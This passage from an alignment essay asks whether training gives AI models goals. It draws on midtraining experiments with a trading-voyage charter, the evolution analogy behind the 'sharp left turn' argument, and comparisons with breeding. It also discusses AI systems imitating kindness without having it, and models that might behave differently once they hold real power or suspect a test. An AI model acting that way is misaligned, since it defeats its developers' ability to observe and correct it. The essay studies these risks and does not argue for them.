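None of these scores establishes that a model has a goal. Tice and colleagues describe their questions as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, and a model can make that prediction without pursuing anything. The evidence would be better if a model sought the same result in new situations and by new means, gave up other things to get it, kept doing so after training on other tasks, and made choices that matched its stated values.

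In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran several of these checks on models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a charter, sharing out the work by fixed rules regardless of price. They trained others on the same amount of text about AIs that choose crews to save money. They then trained all the models on 8,192 example assignments in which the correct crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

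When the charter and the price conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time if it had read about saving money. The examples were identical, so the earlier text determined how the model extended them. *Model spec midtraining* (2026) reports the same kind of result. The charter model also kept following the charter as the extra cost rose, which is one sign of a goal.

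But replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew was enough to reverse the tendency. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and less often the more doing so cost. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a questionnaire would not have revealed that the two models made opposite choices.

The charter also transferred poorly to rules the examples did not demonstrate. The charter documents raised the largest model's compliance with those rules from 19% to 53%. In a smaller model trained by reinforcement learning instead of examples, they made a difference of only 8 percentage points. When allowed to reason before answering, that model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Most conditions had a single training run, and the trading world is much simpler than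 real work. But a second set of experiments, with an invented programming language, also found poor transfer to rules without examples.

A tendency that a little finetuning can reverse may still matter. Once a developer releases a model, its parameters no longer change, and a 90% preference would guide most of its choices. So researchers need to test separately whether a tendency holds across situations and whether it survives further training. Tice and colleagues varied the text from the start of pretraining but tested small models on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI and Anthropic tested larger models in more realistic scenarios but added their documents after pretraining. A stronger test would be to train large models from scratch on different mixtures, give them the same later training, and observe them as agents on long tasks where the suspected goal conflicts with the assigned task.

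## Is pretraining's target single in the sense the evolution argument needs?

People who worried about AI used human evolution as evidence about what training produces long before anyone could test language models for goals. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a well-known statement of the argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that training an AI hard on an exact loss function does not make it represent that function and keep pursuing it in new circumstances. His evidence is that natural selection optimised our ancestors on a "very exact, very simple loss function", inclusive genetic fitness, and humans do not pursue it.

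He also estimates that farming came about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of human intelligence, and he argues that it did not immediately separate what people wanted from what spread their genes. In his account, contraception and other technology later separated them, too quickly for natural selection to correct. He therefore expects many problems with an AI to appear together, after a sudden gain in ability.

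He also explains why abilities should carry over to new situations better than goals do. A learner with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and correcting those errors makes its beliefs more accurate. But if an unwanted goal produces the right behaviour in every training case, there are no errors through which training could correct it.

Soares calls the resulting break a sharp left turn. Early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, since they could not reason about genes. Their descendants can, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they even invented condoms. He expects an AI's good behaviour to fail in the same way when its abilities grow.

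In chapter 4 of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution more narrowly, to show that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. Their pessimism also depends on the premises that developers will miss some of the complications or fail to fix them, and that others will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs.

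The 2022 version relies heavily on the claim that natural selection's target was simple. If even an exact and simple target failed to become the goal of the creatures it shaped, a complicated target should do no better. But if natural selection never had a single target, people may want many things because it favoured many things, and the example is weaker evidence about a process that does have a single target.

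### Is fitness a target or a measurement?

Critics of the argument object that fitness measures selection and is not its target. Suppose a breeder with 100 moths wants lighter ones. One gene controls colour, and each moth carries two copies of it, each either light or dark. The breeder keeps all 36 moths with two light copies, 36 of the 48 with one of each, and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each moth kept contributes 100 reproductive cells, the light version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. Its fitness, the number of copies in the next generation for each copy in this one, is 45, and the dark version's is 32.5. The breeder was selecting for colour, and the two fitness values measure how strongly, so it would be odd to conclude that the breeder was optimising fitness.

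*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) reaches a similar view from within biology. It compares four definitions of fitness and argues that under each one fitness measures the intensity of selection, which would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. Philosophers dispute a stronger view, called statisticalism, which holds that fitness causes nothing and only summarises what happened. *Much Ado About 'N'othing* argues that support for statisticalism has rested on conceptual and mathematical errors. The critics' objection holds whether or not statisticalism is true, because even if fitness is a real tendency to survive and reproduce, which traits produce it depends on the surroundings.

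Defenders of the evolution argument reply that a breeder's choice of colour determines which animals are fit, whereas in nature fitness determines which colours spread. In nineteenth-century England, soot darkened the trees, birds ate the moths they could see, and dark moths became common. When the air cleared, light moths became common again. Survival explains both changes, and a preference for a particular colour explains neither. But a longer description of what selection favoured, "dark on sooty trees, light on clean ones", would have stayed true throughout.

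The critics' best case involves bacteria that can make a toxin and an antidote to it. Both cost energy.

| What most of the bacteria make | What spreads next | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Toxin and antidote | The toxin kills competitors |
| Toxin and antidote | Antidote alone | Every survivor is immune, so the toxin is a wasted cost |
| Antidote alone | Neither | Nobody makes the toxin, so the antidote is a wasted cost |

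The population ends where it began, so a score that depends only on what the bacteria make must end at its starting value and can't have risen at every step. The rule "whatever leaves more copies spreads" held throughout, but no quantity climbed towards a maximum. Selection can even lower average fitness. If some bushes grow trunks and shade their neighbours, trees replace the bushes. The trees then shade one another, spend energy on wood, and leave fewer offspring than the bushes did.

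The defenders can reply that the objection applies equally to training. Each training step moves a model's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss on the current batch of text, just as evolution at any time spreads whatever traits leave more copies. If evolution has no target because the traits it favours change, then training should have none either, because its batches change.

That reply works against anyone who treats the training objective as fixed and the evolutionary one as an illusion. But the bacteria also show a difference between evolution and pretraining. With fixed mixture weights, every batch is a sample from one distribution, and every possible model can be scored by its average loss over that distribution. A developer can test two versions of a model from different points in the run on the same held-out text and find out which is better. Training cannot keep lowering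 that average loss and return to an earlier model. It could go in circles only if the developer kept changing the mixture, such as by switching between code alone and forum posts alone.

### How far have people departed from the target?

How badly evolution "failed" also depends on the measure. If the measure is copies of genes, almost every man does very poorly, since he could have many more children by donating sperm and doesn't. The critics answer that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating to one. Modern people look much more successful when judged by the traits that selection did favour, since most still want children, food, friends and respect. Judged by population, the human brain has been a great success for human genes.

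The two sides also disagree about contraception. Critics point out that long before contraception existed, foragers limited their families by killing or neglecting newborns. In their view, selection gave people a way of weighing children against other things that still works as it always did. Defenders reply that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because the mother has already gone through the strain and danger of pregnancy. Birth rates below replacement in many rich countries support the defenders, though they are too recent to show where the trend will end.

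None of these is the natural standard for judging a language model. People who compare AI with evolution usually want to know whether an AI will do what its developers intended, and evolution has no equivalent because natural selection has no intentions.

### Versions that need no single target

Some defenders therefore give up the claim that evolution had one target. They argue that selection gave humans a variety of drives because the drives had useful effects at the time. Some drives, such as the urge to breathe, specify the behaviour. Others, such as curiosity, fear of death and concern for others, specify almost nothing about how to satisfy them. When circumstances change, these more abstract drives can lead to actions that selection never tested. For example, old drives led people to eradicate smallpox once they understood disease, although nobody had evolved a drive to do so.

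The corresponding worry for AI is that a drive could produce helpful behaviour while people can switch the system off and harmful behaviour when they cannot. The same drive could produce both if it differed from the one the developers thought the system had.

Critics generally accept this version but think it leaves open how large the danger is. A person from an ancient society who heard about the end of smallpox would recognise the motive, though the technology would seem strange. If an AI's goals extended to new situations as recognisably as that, people might be content with the result. The human example shows that changed circumstances can separate a drive from its original effects, but it doesn't show how far the two will separate in another kind of learner.

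A more abstract version of the argument makes two claims. The first is that a learning algorithm with reward function X need not produce a system that wants X. Every nonhuman animal is an example, because it does not know what inclusive genetic fitness is and so cannot want it. The second is that this holds even when the system understands X and knows that a process rewarding X created it. Humans are the usual example, since biologists who understand natural selection don't particularly want more descendants. Both claims are modest, because they could be true even if systems usually adopt their reward as a goal.

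Astral Codex Ten's comparison of next-token prediction with the brain's prediction of its senses also raises the evolution argument's question of whether people value what they were optimized for. Readers of Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a fictional dialogue about the evolution argument, disagreed about whether people want to predict their senses well. One wrote that he cares about it only as a means to other things, while another suspected that he values it for its own sake. Whether people value prediction is less clear than whether they value inclusive fitness.

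### Five senses of "single"

People on both sides say that a process optimises "one thing" without saying what makes it a single thing. The phrase can refer to at least five properties, and neither pretraining nor natural selection has all five. In the last column of the table, "simple target" stands for the version of the evolution argument in *AGI Ruin* and Soares's sharp left turn, "changed circumstances" for the version about drives, and "wanting the reward" for the two claims about learning algorithms.

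| Sense of "single" | Pretraining | Natural selection | Versions that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process minimises or maximises one number | Yes. The program computes a weighted average loss and lowers it. | Only in special cases. Nothing computes a score, and in the bacteria no score could keep rising. | Simple target; wanting the reward |
| Someone can define the target apart from the data or surroundings | In part. The log score needs no particular text, but the average does. | In part. "Leave more copies" needs no particular place, but the traits that do it depend on the place. | Simple target; wanting the reward |
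| The target stays constant | In part. The scoring rule is constant, but the mixture changes at midtraining. | In part. The rule is constant, but climate, rivals and the organisms themselves change what it favours. | Simple target |
| One system can do well on every part | Nearly, for an unlimited learner. In real models, domains compete for capacity. | No. Traits compete for energy, and different places favour different traits. | None |
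| It has a short description that a learner could adopt as a goal | In part. The rule fits in a sentence, but the mixture does not. | In part. "Spread your genes" is short, but biologists have several definitions of fitness, and some are not equivalent. | Simple target; the second claim about wanting the reward |

The version about changed circumstances needs none of the five. It requires only that training favoured some drive because of its effects and that those effects later change. Showing that pretraining has many parts therefore does not refute it, and neither does the bacteria example. The book's chapter on evolution is close to this version, because the complicated link it describes between training and preferences does not require a simple training target.

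The simple-target version is easier to challenge. Its defenders can say that humans departed from natural selection's target, rather than that the target moved, only if the target stayed the same. The general rule about leaving copies did stay the same, but it doesn't specify which traits to have, so it is a simple target only because it leaves out the environment. Pretraining's target is simple in the same way if we state the log score and leave out the data mixture.

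In the first sense, pretraining fits the phrase "exact loss function" better than evolution does. This weakens inferences from evolution to pretraining, whether hopeful or not, because a process without an exact score is an uncertain guide to one that has it. The defenders' principle that we can't tell a wanted goal from an unwanted one by results in training cases does not depend on evolution and is easier to check directly.

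Next-token prediction illustrates that principle well. Suppose that a model did acquire a goal related to its training loss. It might aim to

- give accurate probabilities for text from the training mixture,
- give accurate probabilities for any text it meets,
- make the text it meets easy to predict, or
- make the recorded loss as low as possible by any means.

During pretraining, a model has no influence on the text it has to predict. If it also cannot tamper with the record, all four goals lead to the same predictions, so the loss is the same under each. The goals lead to different behaviour when the model's own output becomes part of the text. A model with the third goal would then steer every conversation towards something repetitive. A short, exact formula for the loss therefore does not determine a single goal, even without considering the data mixture.

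It also isn't clear that developers should want a model to adopt any of these. In Davis's dialogue, the optimist, Simplicia, says that the simplest system that predicts web text is probably just a predictor of web text, with no goal of bringing about text that is easy to predict. She counts its dependence on the training distribution as a success. If she is right, it isn't a problem when a model doesn't adopt the loss as a goal, and the danger lies in other goals it might acquire from the text or later training.

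### Habitats and mixture weights

Natural selection has a counterpart to the mixture weights in one well-defined case, selection in a population spread over several habitats. The statistician Howard Levene analysed this case in 1953. His model includes sexual reproduction, but a simpler asexual model is enough to show the similarity.

Suppose young organisms of types A and B settle at random in wet and dry places. Each kind of place has room for a fixed number of adults, so wet places always supply a share c_1 of the next generation's parents and dry places supply the rest, c_2, however many of the young die there. The adults then mix and reproduce equally. Let p be type A's share of the young, and let a_i and b_i be the two types' chances of surviving in habitat i. Average survival there is

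W_i = p a_i + (1 − p) b_i

and type A's share of the survivors is p a_i / W_i. Its share of the next generation, p′, is the average of these shares over the habitats, weighted by c_1 and c_2. The change in one generation is therefore

p′ − p = p(1 − p) [c_1 (a_1 − b_1)/W_1 + c_2 (a_2 − b_2)/W_2]

The expression in square brackets is the slope of

G(p) = c_1 ln W_1 + c_2 ln W_2

So type A spreads when an increase in p would raise G, and declines when it would lower G. The steps are never so large that they overshoot and reduce it. Because the logarithm curves downwards,

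G(p′) − G(p) ≥ p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

and the right side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.

G is the logarithm of a geometric mean of survival, weighted by each habitat's share. Its negative has the same form as the pretraining loss L_h, with c_i in place of h_i and −ln W_i in place of L_i. A machine learning problem studied by Thudi and colleagues is an even closer match. They looked for the blend of small models that best predicts a target text, and the two calculations are identical if we replace the chance of survival with the probability that a model gives to a piece of text.

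Suppose type A survives 90% of the time in wet places and 30% in dry ones, while type B survives 40% and 60% of the time. Selection then leads to these populations:

| Wet places' share of parents | Type A in the final population | Type B in the final population |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 40% | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 88% | 12% |
| 80% | 100% | 0% |

The chances of survival are the same in every row. Only the habitat shares differ, and they determine whether a type disappears, just as the mixture weights determined whether a small model stored any of the invented biographies.

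The result holds only if the young settle at random, the adults mix completely, each habitat supplies a fixed share of parents, and a type's chance of survival does not depend on how common it is. If habitats with more survivors supplied more parents, an ordinary average would replace the geometric one. With equal amounts of wet and dry land, type A's average survival is 60% and type B's is 50%, so A would take over instead of settling at 60% of the population. Among the bacteria, a type's survival does depend on how common it is, which is why their proportions can cycle. Levene's version adds random mating, which changes the speed of selection but not its direction for a single gene with two variants.

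A geometric mean also appears when conditions vary over time instead of place, and *On geometric mean fitness* traces the concept of geometric mean fitness to that problem. Suppose a type doubles in good years and shrinks to 40% of its numbers in bad ones. Its average growth factor is 1.2, but a good year and a bad one together multiply its numbers by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so it dies out if the two kinds of year are equally common. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether the geometric mean is the right definition of fitness when generations overlap, and some favour different measures for different cases.

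Under Levene's conditions, then, natural selection does raise one number, which is a weighted sum over different environments. This supports the middle position in the dispute, that "one thing" and "many things" can both be true of the same process, because the sum is one quantity but different traits raise different terms in it.

The analogy to pretraining fails in several ways. A population can keep both types, each better in its own habitat, while training produces one set of parameters that has to serve every domain. Organisms also change their surroundings, as trees do when they shade the ground, whereas the mixture weights in an ordinary training run don't depend on what the model has learned. DoReMi, which gives more weight to domains where a small model lags, is an exception. The largest difference is that developers choose their mixture weights, while no one decided how much of the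 land would be wet. A developer can first decide what a model should be good at and then look for a mixture that produces it.

### Training as breeding

Selective breeding may be a better comparison than natural selection if people choose the conditions. A breeder decides which animals reproduce and where they live, much as a developer decides which text to collect and how much of each kind to use. Supporters of this comparison, including one who developed it at length in 2026, point to dogs. Over thousands of years, people bred wolves into animals with lower stress hormones and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Most breeds rarely attack people unless their breeders selected them for aggression. Dogs look fairly well aligned with what their breeders wanted, even though they look no better aligned than humans with the goal of spreading their genes in any environment.

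Davis's Simplicia makes the same argument. If farmers breed cows for milk, nobody says the cows were "really" bred for fitness. By the same standard, natural selection bred humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease, and people still do most of those things. On this description, training for something and getting it is much more common than the evolution argument suggests.

She adds that AI training gives far more detailed guidance than either evolution or breeding. Natural selection depends only on which genes become more common, and many different sets of drives could produce that result. Pretraining corrects a model at every token, billions of times over, which rules out far more of the possible systems. A developer can also choose the training situations in fine detail.

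Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the processes differ, but they draw the opposite conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), a supplement on the book's website, they say the most important difference they know of is how much information each process can store. The human genome has 3 billion bases, or about 750 megabytes, and natural selection has to build a whole brain from it, which favours simple solutions. Genes for real friendship were a simple way to make an ancestor look like a good friend, because a complete guide to lying would not fit in the genome. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's parameters, can store a vast number of conversational patterns and depends less on such shortcuts. It could therefore produce a system that predicts friendly talk without being friendly, just as a system can predict what drunk people say without getting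 drunk.

At Allen-Zhu and Li's upper estimate of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, the larger Olmo 3 model could store 64 billion bits, about ten times what the genome holds. This extra capacity does not settle the argument, because it lets a model imitate kindness without having it and also lets a model represent ideas that no genome contains, including a detailed account of what its developers want. Supporters of the breeding comparison stress the second possibility. A model can define inclusive genetic fitness on request, while humans took thousands of years to discover the concept. But a model can understand an idea without caring about it, so this shows only that training has a suitable concept to connect to the model's behaviour.

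Evolution and pretraining also differ in what they adjust. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes evolution as an outer process that selects among learners. Each learner starts from scratch, takes billions of steps for every one the outer process takes, and then dies. Developers do not train AIs this way. The essay also estimates that if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns passes into lasting culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On that account, human ability rose suddenly when knowledge began to build up between lifetimes, and pretraining has no such loss to overcome because every update stays in the same model. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's claim about timing, but it is weaker against the worry about drives, which could lead to new behaviour whether circumstances change slowly or quickly.

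### Unintended results of breeding

Doomimir, the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, gives two examples of breeding that did not produce what the breeders wanted. Selecting insects for small group size produced insects that ate larvae instead of having fewer young. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less.

The hen example is easy to reproduce with numbers. Suppose a gentle hen lays six eggs a week. A bully lays seven, but makes every other hen in its coop lay one fewer.

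| Coop of five hens | Eggs from each gentle hen | Eggs from each bully | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullies | 6 | none | 30 |
| One bully | 5 | 7 | 27 |
| All bullies | none | 3 | 15 |

In a mixed coop, a farmer who breeds from the best layer always picks a bully, and total egg production falls by half once every hen is a bully. The farmer controls the breeding completely and measures eggs accurately, but makes the mistake of measuring each hen instead of each coop. Measuring groups can also go wrong, as the insects show, because eating larvae also makes a group smaller.

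Simplicia answers that such results surprise only a breeder who has not thought carefully about the pressures involved. She is partly right, since anyone who works through the table can see the problem, but her standard is hard to meet. Gururangan and colleagues' replica of GPT-3's quality filter favoured student newspapers from richer areas because it had learned what its examples had in common, including things that nobody meant by "quality". Tice and colleagues' model, trained on text about badly behaved AI, misbehaved less than an ordinary model after assistant training, which a simple rule about breeding from good examples would not predict.

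Dense supervision has a similar limit. It determines what a model should do only in the cases it covers, and elsewhere the model does whatever it already tends to do. In the trading experiment by Baines and colleagues, models given identical examples made opposite choices, depending on the text they had been given earlier. This result also gives the optimists some support, because the researchers had chosen the earlier text and got the tendency they intended. However, changing 2% of the examples reversed that tendency.

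Doomimir argues more generally that results depend on the training cases, the new cases and the search method together. He thinks the shortest program that does arithmetic correctly for every number up to some enormous limit would probably also work beyond it. No comparable result covers goals. Simplicia agrees that the details matter, and concludes that researchers should study them to learn which training produces which behaviour. They disagree mostly about how precise that knowledge has to be. He compares a safe outcome to recovering Shakespeare's lost plays exactly, and she asks how much a good approximation would lose.

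Dogs also don't show what would happen with a far more capable animal. A dog that became much more intelligent than people might keep its affection for them, or it might build a world full of ideal owners with no place for the existing ones. Even a supporter of the breeding comparison raises this possibility. Ordinary breeding doesn't test it, because dogs have few ways to change their surroundings and depend on people for food.

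Some defenders of the original argument worry most about how an AI would behave once it had real power, and they regard developers' inability to observe this beforehand as the main weakness of the breeding comparison. For humans, the important change was from having few options to having a great many, and an AI that gained real power would go through a similar change. Developers can stage a situation in which a model appears to have such power, but a capable model may suspect a test. Choosing the training text gives developers more control than natural selection had over us, but it does not let them observe how a model would behave with real power.
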